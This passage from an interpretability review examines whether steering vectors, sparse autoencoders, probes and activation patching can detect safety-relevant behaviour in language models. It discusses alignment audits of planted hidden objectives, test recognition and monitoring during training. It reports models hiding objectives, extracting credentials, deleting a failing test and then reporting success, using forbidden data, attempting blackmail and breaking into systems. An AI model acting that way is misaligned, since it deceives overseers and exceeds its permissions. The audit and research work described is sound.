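which is in the middle of the typical range. A large push along any $r_i$ includes a large push along $s$, which is enough to cause a refusal, while $t_i$ affects the wording. Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern with SAEs, in which a small core of entries was active for many kinds of refusal and a longer list was specific to one or a few. (Part of the similarity may come from the method, because most of the directions subtract an average over the same pool of harmless prompts.)

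Ablation revealed differences that strong steering had hidden. Removing the direction for safety refusals suppressed those refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond their abilities or addressed to them as people. Arditi and colleagues had tested harmful requests and found the direction that matters for those requests. Of the 11 directions, the safety direction was the closest to theirs.

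Joad and colleagues found 11 directions because they prepared 11 sets of prompts, and Arditi and colleagues found one because they kept only one, so neither number shows how many mechanisms the model has.

### Averages that conceal failures

Most reports of successful steering give an average over many inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, examined inputs individually, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions and two models. For each question, they measured the model's score for the answer that shows the target behaviour minus its score for the other answer. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope, which they call *steerability*, is positive if steering works as intended.

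In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions. An average can easily hide this. If 60 questions have a slope of 2 and 40 have a slope of −1, the average is 0.8, which looks like a modest success. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note, describes a set of questions about gun rights where the average rose smoothly with steering strength, even though steering had the opposite of its intended effect on a significant fraction of them. Its author had made the same mistake of trusting an average with an SAE feature that seemed important for identifying who receives something in a sentence, but that mattered for only one of the two orders in which the names can appear.

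Some of the variation in Tan and colleagues' results came from the format of the answers rather than the behaviour. In some datasets, steering worked better when the intended answer was labelled A, and in others when it was labelled B. Whether the answer was "Yes" or "No" also mattered. These effects remained even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the examples they used to make the vectors. A vector named after self-awareness may therefore succeed partly because of the test's format.

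*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven formats for the examples used to build a steering vector. All seven worked on average but often backfired on individual questions. The resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, but no format was clearly better than the others.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis covering 36 datasets and one model, Braun (2026) found two better predictors of whether steering works. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed the same way, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Tan and colleagues also suggest that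 the datasets may have been too small or of poor quality, or that one label may cover several behaviours that the model represents separately.

If Braun is right, steering shares the bias of the tools it is supposed to check. It will tend to confirm the concepts that linear tools describe well, and when it fails on other concepts, the failure will look like evidence that the model lacks them.

### Reading a concept and writing it

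*AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), compares steering methods on hundreds of concepts in two Gemma models. A language model gives each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three,

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

so an answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and a single 0 reduces the whole score to 0. The benchmark also measures how well each method detects a concept, as the probability that a text containing it gets a higher score than a text without it.

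| Method | Detection | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE entry | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking the model to include a concept worked far better than steering with any of the three interpretability tools. Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering, so failed steering doesn't show that a probe's direction is meaningless. When Wu and colleagues chose SAE entries by how well they detected the concept, detection improved greatly, but steering got slightly worse.

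Stronger steering also made the models worse at following instructions, whichever method Wu and colleagues used. They chose the best strength for each concept before scoring it, so these scores already allow for that trade-off.

The concepts came from a public list of labels for SAE entries, so the benchmark tested concepts that an SAE had supposedly found already. That should have favoured SAEs, but the labels were often shallow and sometimes described little more than a particular word. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the poor result partly reflects bad labels. They relabelled entries by matching them to the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept up to 50 of the best matches for each forum and layer. On several forums, SAE steering then scored about as well as LoRA did in *AxBench*, but still below prompting.

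The comparison with LoRA favors SAE steering, because the LoRA score came from the original labels, which were harder to understand. Prompting improved with the new labels, so LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen show that some SAE entries steer well and have accurate names. But they selected the entries and tuned the steering strength for each one, so their result is weak evidence about a typical entry.

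In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs and tested whether those with more interpretable entries were better for steering. The rank correlation was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They then chose entries by how much they changed the model's next-word predictions, which improved steering scores by about half. Among these more effective entries, the correlation with interpretability disappeared. Choosing dictionary entries for their clear descriptions therefore does not select the ones that most influence what the model writes.

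### When the name predicts the wrong effect

Anthropic builds *emotion vectors* by contrasting a model's activations on stories in which characters feel different emotions. In its 2026 work on them, steering toward desperation made harmful behaviour more likely and steering toward calm made it less likely, as one would expect from the vectors' names.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a steering experiment that used transcripts of coding sessions in which Claude had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files that the user hadn't asked it to delete. Researchers cut each transcript just before the act and had an early version of Mythos Preview continue from there. Steering toward "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely, and steering toward frustration or paranoia made them less likely, which one would not have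 predicted from the names. Steering toward traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" also made them less likely.

The emotion vectors may still have accurate names. Steering toward peacefulness also made the model less likely to reason before acting, and this reasoning usually reduced the chance of a destructive action. Anthropic suspects that positive emotions push the model to act immediately and negative ones make it stop and think. If so, the vectors affected behaviour by changing whether the model reasoned first, which their names don't describe. Steering toward calm could then reduce harm caused by desperation but increase harm caused by haste.

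To see whether the model normally works this way, which steering alone can't show, the researchers measured the same vectors in transcripts without steering. Positive emotions were stronger just before destructive actions than just before the model paused to think, while negative emotions and careful traits were weaker. Because of this choice of comparison, the vectors may track the absence of thinking more closely than destructiveness.

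### A feature that suppresses an act in both directions

In another session, Mythos Preview had to submit a signed code change but lacked the credentials to sign it. After the user objected that the model had done this before, it searched the system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. An SAE feature that Anthropic labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points, most strongly when the model proposed reading the memory.

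Turning the feature down reduced the search for credentials, and the model tried to finish the task by ordinary means. This suggests that the feature promotes the search. But turning it up also reduced the search, because the model often called the task unsafe and refused to continue. A researcher who ran only the second experiment would probably conclude that the feature protects against misbehaviour.

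A straight-line measure such as steerability could miss the effect completely. If the model searched for credentials in 10% of attempts at strength −1, 50% at 0 and 10% at 1, the best-fitting line would be flat. In some other sessions, a moderate increase made the bad action more common and a larger one made it less common, so the direction of the effect depended on the strength.

Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is wrong, so a small increase makes the action more prominent as an option and a large one triggers a refusal. The suppression appeared well before the steering was strong enough to make the model incoherent, so general damage to the model is probably not the cause. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature were all negative and intense, including "disgusted" and "enraged", but even the closest had a cosine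 similarity of only 0.13, so they support the explanation only weakly.

The effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of Mythos Preview's training, so a description of a feature based on steering one version of a model may be wrong for the next version.

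## Results from safety audits

Alignment audits, in which people or AI agents search a model for hidden or unintended behaviour, are the most direct test of whether interpretability tools miss what matters for safety. In some audits, researchers planted the behaviour, so they know what the audit should find. In others, researchers examined a company's own model before or during its release, and nobody knows what a complete search would have found.

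### A hidden objective and four teams

The Claude Haiku 3.5 variant that put chocolate in recipes came from an audit that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They had trained the model to believe that reward models, which score its answers during training, have a fixed set of biases, such as favouring recipes with chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. The model catered to these biases and concealed that it was doing so. Four teams had to find this objective. Some could only send the model text and read its replies (black-box access), while others could also examine its internals (white-box access). Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found the objective.

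That counts against the strongest form of the worry, but it doesn't show how much a sparse autoencoder (SAE) contributed. Marks and colleagues also introduced methods that need no access to activations. One is to have the model write the user's next message, which may reveal what the model has learned to hide in its own replies. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of a tool from the skill of the people using it, and a team can't repeat the audit once it knows the answer.

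*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an automated auditor that later attempted the same challenge. It had chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, and it uncovered the hidden goal. In one example, it used interpretability to guess that the model recommends bottled water too often, then checked and found that it does.

The Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, also detects signs of this model's hidden objective. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports readings from the start of the model's answers to unrelated questions (such as 17 times 23), requests that trigger a habit (such as one for a banana bread recipe), and questions about the model itself. "Reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 words for all three types of prompt. Neither word appeared in readings from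 a version of the model without the hidden objective.

However, the researchers knew the secret and were looking for those two words. Most of the top words, such as "chat", "assistant" and "bot", would apply to any chatbot. An auditor who didn't know the secret would have to notice that "bias" didn't fit with the others. Comparing with the clean version makes that much easier, but auditors of a real model don't usually have one.

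### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests

Nobody deliberately trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 to recognise tests, so its test recognition is a better guide to what the tools can do with natural behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for instance by deleting files that would incriminate it. In over 80% of them the model wrote that it was being tested, and it misbehaved in none.

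To find out what training had changed, the researchers compared an early version of the model with the final one and ranked SAE features by how much more active they had become. A feature they labelled "fake or suspicious content" ranked first on the tempting scenarios. They chose four features from this comparison, six others that seemed related, and four difference vectors built from pairs of prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. They then subtracted each of the 14 from the model's activations, one at a time.

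All 14 steering interventions made the model mention tests less often. Misbehaviour rose to 8–9% with the most effective ones, but with most it was either zero or between 1% and 5%. Steering with ten random SAE features of the same size produced no misbehaviour, so the strength of the steering alone doesn't explain the result. The familiar 8% figure comes from the most effective of the 14 interventions, at strengths the researchers had tuned to have the largest effect without ruining the model's answers. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios with no steering.

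The effect also depended heavily on the scenarios:

| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misbehaviour without steering | Misbehaviour with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting situations | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* attributes Sonnet 4.5's good behavior in safety audits to its ability to recognize tests. The system card supports a weaker conclusion. An early version of the model recognized tests less often and occasionally misbehaved without steering. With steering, it misbehaved far more than the final version did, and sometimes more than Sonnet 4. Anthropic infers that training had also improved the model in ways unrelated to tests, which seems right.

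The four features from the comparison predicted ordinary behaviour poorly. The researchers ran the early version ten times on each scenario and checked whether the features distinguished good runs from bad ones. Among runs in which the model didn't mention a test, they did so only slightly better than chance, and most of the variation between runs came from something else.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* repeats the experiment with the Jacobian lens. In the scenario, Sonnet 4.5 reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to decommission the model that day. The lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments, the share of runs in which the model called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail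 in 13 of 180 runs (7%), up from 0. In most of the other runs, it refused because it considered blackmail wrong.

The 7% and 8% figures are close partly by luck, since the scenarios differ. But researchers chose directions in two quite different ways and reached the same conclusion, so that conclusion probably doesn't depend on a quirk of the SAE.

### What suppression leaves behind

When steering produces no misbehaviour, as with the financial crimes, the model may behave well in those scenarios, or it may still recognise the test through something the researchers didn't suppress.

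Even a positive steering result may not show how often a model would misbehave in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves unless it recognises a test, which it can do from either of two signals, $a$ and $b$. Researchers who know only about $a$ remove it, but $b$ is still active in 92 of their 100 scenarios, so the model misbehaves in the other 8. A second model has only signal $a$ but would behave well in 92 of the scenarios for ethical reasons, so removing $a$ also leads to misbehaviour in 8. The steering experiment gives the same result for both models, although in real use the first would misbehave at every opportunity and the second only occasionally.

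Subtracting the vectors could also cause the opposite error. If a vector represented something about ethics as well as tests, subtracting it would make the model behave worse for reasons unrelated to test recognition. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the prompts used to build the difference vectors don't mention good or bad behaviour, and the SAE features don't seem to represent such behaviour.

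Another method looks for test recognition without choosing a direction at all. It exaggerates whatever changed between an older model's scores for the next token and a newer one's:

$$s_{\text{amplified}} = s_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}})$$

If Sonnet 4 gives the word "test" a score of 2 and Sonnet 4.5 gives it 3, then amplification with $\alpha = 1$ produces a score of 4. Text generated with the amplified scores mentioned tests more often and often earlier, including in a scenario where the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 did not mention one. This suggests that the model can lean toward recognising a test without saying so, but it does not show how much recognition remains in a steering experiment.

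Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview compared two white-box measures of whether the model recognised a test without saying so. The first was an activation verbaliser, the part of a natural language autoencoder that describes activations in text, applied just before each of the model's replies. After researchers removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing, 7.6% of replies in automated audits showed recognition, usually unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Only seven of about 2,700 replies from real coding sessions inside the company showed any recognition. The second measure was a linear probe built from prompts that did or didn't announce a test. Anthropic found it noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbaliser's results, so at least one of the measures must be missing a good deal of recognition or detecting some that isn't there.

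Steering an earlier version of Mythos Preview away from recognising tests made it cooperate somewhat more with users who wanted to misuse it. Deception hardly changed, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The controls were stricter in one respect than those for Sonnet 4.5, because they included difference vectors built from harmless pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. However, these controls can't reveal a second signal.

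More recent models recognise tests more often. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that the model's internal representations seem largely to distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the audit transcripts, and a judge scored each one for how much test recognition seemed to shape the model's behaviour. The score was high enough to link recognition to a particular choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. These figures come from a forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, which argues that the company gives little or no estimate of how recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This criticism is fair, because a prevalence figure doesn't distinguish a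 model that refuses to help with a crime because it suspects a test from one that notices the test and refuses anyway, and the first is much more worrying.

### Monitoring a model during training

Anthropic also used SAE features to look for problems while training Mythos Preview, the first time it had done so on this scale. Researchers listed concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and used pairs of contrasting texts to find features for them. They regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged any in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception, and people reviewed the most worrying groups.

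Safety audits have found real problems. In one case, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for its scoring criteria, which it eventually found. In another, a bug left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while it planned this. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as moral.

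The number of flags doesn't measure how often the model misbehaved. With a threshold at the top 1%, each feature flags about one ordinary transcript in a hundred by design. A pipeline with 50 unrelated features would flag about 39% of ordinary transcripts ($1 - 0.99^{50}$), so the results depend on how those transcripts are then sorted. The pipeline also doesn't estimate what it missed. If the dictionary has no entry for a concept, the pipeline won't flag any transcript for it.

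In one task, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying the test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. At roughly 10% of tokens, the activation verbaliser produced phrases about a grader and whether the grader would penalise the deletion. The researchers found a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature for knowingly breaking rules, but none for awareness of a grader. They trusted the verbaliser and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature.

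This audit result comes closest to showing that a standard tool missed something relevant to safety that another tool revealed, but it isn't conclusive. The model had read in its instructions that most of its reward depended on the failing tests, so the copy of the model that writes the descriptions could have inferred that a grader was likely. The researchers also didn't test whether thoughts of a grader affected what the model did. The misconduct itself, a deletion, was visible in the transcript.

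Treating the absence of worrying SAE features as evidence of innocence is riskier. In another session, the model had been told not to read certain database records, but a search it wrote was too broad and returned the answer to its task. It used the answer without saying so. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the broad search was an accident. That is probably right, given that features for cheating became strongly active as soon as the answer appeared. But the inference depends on how well the SAE's dictionary covers bad intentions, which nobody has measured.

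Anthropic's researchers struggled to use internal representations to explain why misbehaviour changed over training. In some cases a much cruder tool worked best, and they found the cause by searching the training data for key phrases from the behaviour.

### Classifiers for known concepts

Anthropic had listed the monitoring pipeline's concepts in advance. When the concepts are already known, a linear probe is a serious alternative to an SAE, and Anthropic could have trained one on the same pairs of texts it used to pick out the features.

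Peng and colleagues summarise a 2025 study in which Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. One classifier used Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text, and another used the SAE's entries for the same activations. The SAE classifier did no better, even when training examples were scarce, one answer was much rarer than the other, or some labels were wrong. A short list of meaningful features ought to help most in those conditions.

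Peng and colleagues' explanation is that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. This is true but incomplete, because an SAE can also make it possible to use information that a linear probe can't read from the original activation, such as an exclusive or. On these tasks, any such gain was evidently too small to put the SAE ahead.

A probe that outperforms a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a task about basketball players is not necessarily a reliable lie detector. To train a deception probe, researchers need examples of deception, and the easiest to produce are false statements that a model makes on request. The probe might then learn to recognise falsehood or fiction, and miss a lie made entirely of true but misleading statements. Sheshadri and colleagues mention probes that detected when "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave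 after a cue, were about to misbehave. That is encouraging, but the behaviour was deliberately trained, and recognising a cue may be easier than recognising a lie.

*AuditBench* includes a related test of steering instead of probing. Sheshadri and colleagues built an honesty vector from pairs of honest and dishonest answers and used it to steer models that were concealing a planted behaviour. Auditors with this tool succeeded in 22.3% of audits, compared with 35.5% for auditors who could only chat with the model. Steering often produced confessions to misbehaviour the models didn't have, and the auditors followed these false leads. Evidently, a direction that separates honest from dishonest answers in the examples can have a quite different effect on a model that is concealing a behaviour.

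### AuditBench and the automated auditor

Human teams can't repeat an audit, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and a habit of inventing citations. They made four versions of the model for each behaviour, or 56 models in total. The agent could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool, for 896 audits per tool.

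| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes a varied set of prompts, runs them all and gives the agent the results. Adding it took the tools from useless to most effective, mostly because the agent used them badly by itself. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, the agent never tried it.

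SAEs gave little benefit on any kind of target, but they did help with a model biased against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE's features for AI governance and criticism of government systems led the agent to ask about policy. However, the agent found the bias in 15 of 16 attempts by continuing raw text with a helper, and in 14 of 16 with *activation oracles*, which are models trained to answer questions about activations.

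The SAE tool may have performed poorly partly because of its design. It took activations from 50 general-purpose prompts, listed the 50 strongest features at each token, and discarded tokens where another model judged that the features had no common theme. This makes the output readable but also removes anything unfamiliar. The general-purpose prompts are also a problem. One model praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it and treated other people normally, and no white-box tool helped the agent discover this. If none of the 50 prompts came from an Anthropic researcher, the activations may have contained no sign of the behaviour. Having the model write the user's messages worked in 15 of 16 attempts on one version, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

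Sometimes the agent failed to use relevant evidence from the SAE. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE showed a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. It also misread clear written evidence from another tool, so the problem wasn't limited to SAEs. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a fairly weak auditor by the standards of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to need less help.

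### Why planted behaviours may be easier to find

The four versions of each AuditBench model show how much depends on the way a behaviour gets in. Some models learned theirs from conversations that demonstrated it, others from 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model had shown it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained every model not to confess. The milder method gave it good answers to imitate, and the harsher one also penalised confessions. The change in success from adding a white-box tool, averaged over five such tools, was:

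| How the model learned the behaviour | Milder training against confessing | Harsher training against confessing |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | About 0 | −3.8 points |

White-box tools helped only where auditing was easiest. A study that used only models trained on documents with the milder method would have made interpretability look much more effective.

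Training on documents probably helps because it teaches a model to describe its behaviour as well as perform it. Models trained this way confessed more readily, and tools that look for words may also work better on them. For example, the Jacobian lens paper examined a model that was trained on documents about cheating on coding tasks and then learned to cheat through practice. When the model began to answer an ordinary coding request, the lens showed "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". Much of this signal was already present after training on the documents alone. The lens showed no signal on requests unrelated to code, so an auditor who tested only ordinary conversation would have passed the model.

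The way researchers install a behaviour also limits its complexity. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a small set of added weights that could change each of the model's weight matrices only by a sum of 64 simple terms:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{64} u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term reads one direction $v_i$ from its input and writes one direction $u_i$ to its output. Activations in this model have 8,192 entries, so the change can write to only a tiny part of the space. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* isolates planted behaviours by keeping only the strongest such term in the difference between the trained model's weights and the original's. A planted behaviour can therefore come close to what linear tools assume about concepts. Behaviour that emerges throughout training isn't limited in this way, although the steering results for Sonnet 4.5 suggest that some of it is also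 fairly simple.

Records of successful audits can hide this difference. Suppose a company's models contain ten simple problems and ten diffuse ones, and its tools find 90% of the simple problems and 10% of the diffuse ones. The company would find ten problems, nine of them simple, and could easily conclude that its models' problems are nearly always simple and that its tools handle them well.

An audit can miss cases without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The scan had missed some transcripts, and staff found a fourth case among them while preparing material for an outside evaluator. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. Finding all the known cases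 again is a useful check, but four is a small number, and a scan that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, unknown misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, partly because the company's alignment assessments haven't found any. The report also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that misalignment confined to particular contexts may be harder to find. How reassuring a clean assessment is depends on how often the same assessment would catch a problem that arose naturally, and the evidence on that comes largely from planted problems.

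### Searching for what nobody has named

Peng and colleagues' argument that SAEs are for finding concepts nobody could have named beforehand would account for the poor results on the 113 tasks, since every one of those concepts was known in advance. The successes they cite come from open-ended searches, such as finding which concepts in a headline predict how many people click on it. (They don't rule out using SAEs for known concepts, where they see more positive results appearing.)

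Some of the audit evidence supports them. The researchers who studied Sonnet 4.5 could rank a list of features from the SAE, so they didn't have to guess that "fake or suspicious content" would grow most on their scenarios. They could then have switched to other tools, such as the difference vector for fictional scenarios. Subtracting that vector increased several kinds of worrying behaviour, about as broadly as subtracting the feature did.

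*AuditBench* is harder to reconcile with the position, because looking for a hidden behaviour is a clear case of searching for an unknown concept. The SAE was supposed to have the advantage there, but it added little. A defender can reply that the SAE often surfaced the right feature and a weak agent failed to follow it up, which is true of the programming case. But running hundreds of varied prompts and reading the answers also turns up things that nobody named beforehand, and it worked better than the SAE.

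Peng and colleagues also use "unknown" in a limited sense, to mean a concept the researcher couldn't have specified as the answer, even if it is as familiar as surprise. An SAE can point to such a concept because someone reading the example texts will recognise it. But a model might plan harm using a concept for which people have no word. If that concept had an SAE entry, its example texts would look unrelated, and the filter in *AuditBench* would probably have discarded the entry.

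## How interpretability researchers choose what to study

The SAE tool in *AuditBench* discarded whatever another model couldn't interpret. Researchers can similarly narrow what they study before an experiment begins, by picking a question that their method handles well. *Activation patching*, a common method for finding which parts of a model produce an answer, has strict requirements for what it can be used to study.

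### What activation patching needs from a task

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with an example about landmarks. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing one component's output with the saved version. If the answer shifts from Rome toward Paris, that component deals with the landmark or recalling its location. The researcher then repeats this for the other components.

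The usual measure is the score the model gives "Rome" minus the score it gives "Paris". Suppose this difference is 6 in the Colosseum run, −4 in the Louvre run and 1 after patching. The patch has then moved the answer halfway:

$$\frac{6 - 1}{6 - (-4)} = 0.5$$

This works well because the prompts have the same shape and each answer is one word. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) explains that standard algorithms for finding *circuits* (sets of components responsible for a behaviour) need each prompt to have a partner with the same number of tokens, because they swap activations position by position. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, grades a dataset before searching for a circuit. Its checks include whether paired prompts have equal token counts, each answer is a single token, and the model answers correctly often enough.

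In one favourite task, which passes the checks easily, the model reads "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" and has to name Mary. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) still uses this task, along with subject–verb agreement and multiple-choice questions, and calls all three established. The behaviour of a model that slowly misleads a user over forty messages would fail nearly every check, because nobody can write an honest conversation that matches the deceptive one token for token, and the deception isn't in any single word.

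In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) use the term "streetlight interpretability" for researchers' deliberate selection of tasks that were simple to define and study. They report that attempts on arbitrary tasks have gone less well. Many of the review's contributors did this kind of work themselves, so their account is fairly direct evidence that methods influence topics. They object that the easy tasks make finding circuits look less difficult than it is.

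Researchers sometimes reshape a question to fit their tools. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) patched facts such as which country Rome is the capital of. To make sure the next token would differ between paired prompts, the researchers listed possible answers in the prompt and told the model to reply with one of them. This is a reasonable fix, but a model given "Italy" in the prompt may pick it out instead of recalling it.

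The partner prompt also limits what patching can reveal. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) says that the partner "essentially defines the task". Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds components that treat the two people differently, but misses any that register a political leader, because they do the same thing in both runs. Similarly, if a model recognises both prompts as tests, patching between them won't reveal that recognition. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that even paraphrasing the pairs can yield very different circuits for what a person would consider the same task.

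Patching one component at a time can also miss components that only work together. If an answer requires both A and B, restoring either one alone changes nothing. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much single patches can miss in an idealised case. A cubic formula in two quantities can have ten terms, and single patches can't detect the three that combine both quantities ($xy$, $x^2y$ and $xy^2$), or 30% of the total. With five quantities, 40 of the 56 terms combine at least two, so the undetectable share rises to 71.4%. A real model may use few of these combinations, and how much single patches miss depends on how its components connect.

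Some of the usual requirements for patching are only conveniences. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) applies patching to models that read values off bar charts, and scores each complete answer by summing the log probabilities of its tokens. This allows longer answers, though it is still hard to find a matched counterpart for a long conversation.

### Models that come with tools

Tools also affect which models people study. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), a reproduction study, used GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B because the original study had, then added Llama 3.1 8B. All three came from TransformerLens, a free library that makes activations easy to read and change. Replications have a good reason to reuse the original models, but as a result an early choice made for convenience can last for years.

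The incentive is stronger where a tool takes a lot of computing to build. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that training cross-layer transcoders (transcoders that span several layers) for a model with nine billion weights can take thousands of hours on a specialised chip. A single SAE takes less computing, but researchers often want one for every layer. Free collections such as Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Qwen Scope remove the need for this training, but only for the models they cover. A student who needs SAE results by the end of term has a good reason to pick Gemma over an open model with no collection, whatever the research question.

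SAE researchers often use Gemma. *AxBench* tested two Gemma models, and Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers on Gemma 2 9B. This is weak evidence that the free SAEs for Gemma caused the choice, because Gemma models are also small, capable and easy to download. A better test would measure how a model's share of papers changes after free SAEs are released for it, and compare that with the change for similar models that have none.

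### What a count of papers would need

No one seems to have counted interpretability papers by model, method and task across the whole field. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) comes closest but covers only grammar. It reviews 337 articles on transformers' syntactic abilities and records 3,074 results. BERT accounted for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together accounted for 58%. Most of the research was on topics such as parts of speech and agreement, which Graichen and colleagues describe as relatively easy to study with current tools, especially in English. Researchers paid much less attention to negation, ellipsis and other phenomena that depend on meaning as well as grammar.

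We would expect this pattern if researchers studied what is easy to measure, but it has other plausible causes. Graichen and colleagues attribute BERT's dominance to its early release, strong performance and suitability for many questions. The benchmarks suggest more strongly that tools steer research. Of the 42 studies that used one, 29 used BLiMP, which checks whether a model prefers a correct sentence to a nearly identical incorrect one, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" to "Many girls insulted herself". BLiMP can test only the rules that such pairs can express, so it narrows the subject in much the same way as patching.

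The review also gives some evidence that researchers drop tools. After an influential critique of probing appeared in 2022, the number of probing studies on BERT-like models fell from 27 that year to 11 the next. But syntax research as a whole peaked in 2022 and was moving away from BERT-like models, so the critique probably explains only part of the fall.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a broader survey, labels each paper by the kind of component it studies and the methods it uses, but not by model or task. A count that could show tools driving the choice of topics would need both of those labels. It would also need to record which tools were freely available for each model when the work began, and how widely people used the model, since popular models should attract more papers anyway. The hardest part would be rating how much each task matters, ideally using judges who don't know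 which tools suit it. Researchers also lack a complete list of what a language model does, comparable to the finite list of genes that geneticists can count against.

Such a count would take a lot of work. Graichen and colleagues screened 636 candidate articles for a single topic and annotated 32 variables, 28 of them entirely by hand.

### Google DeepMind's testimony

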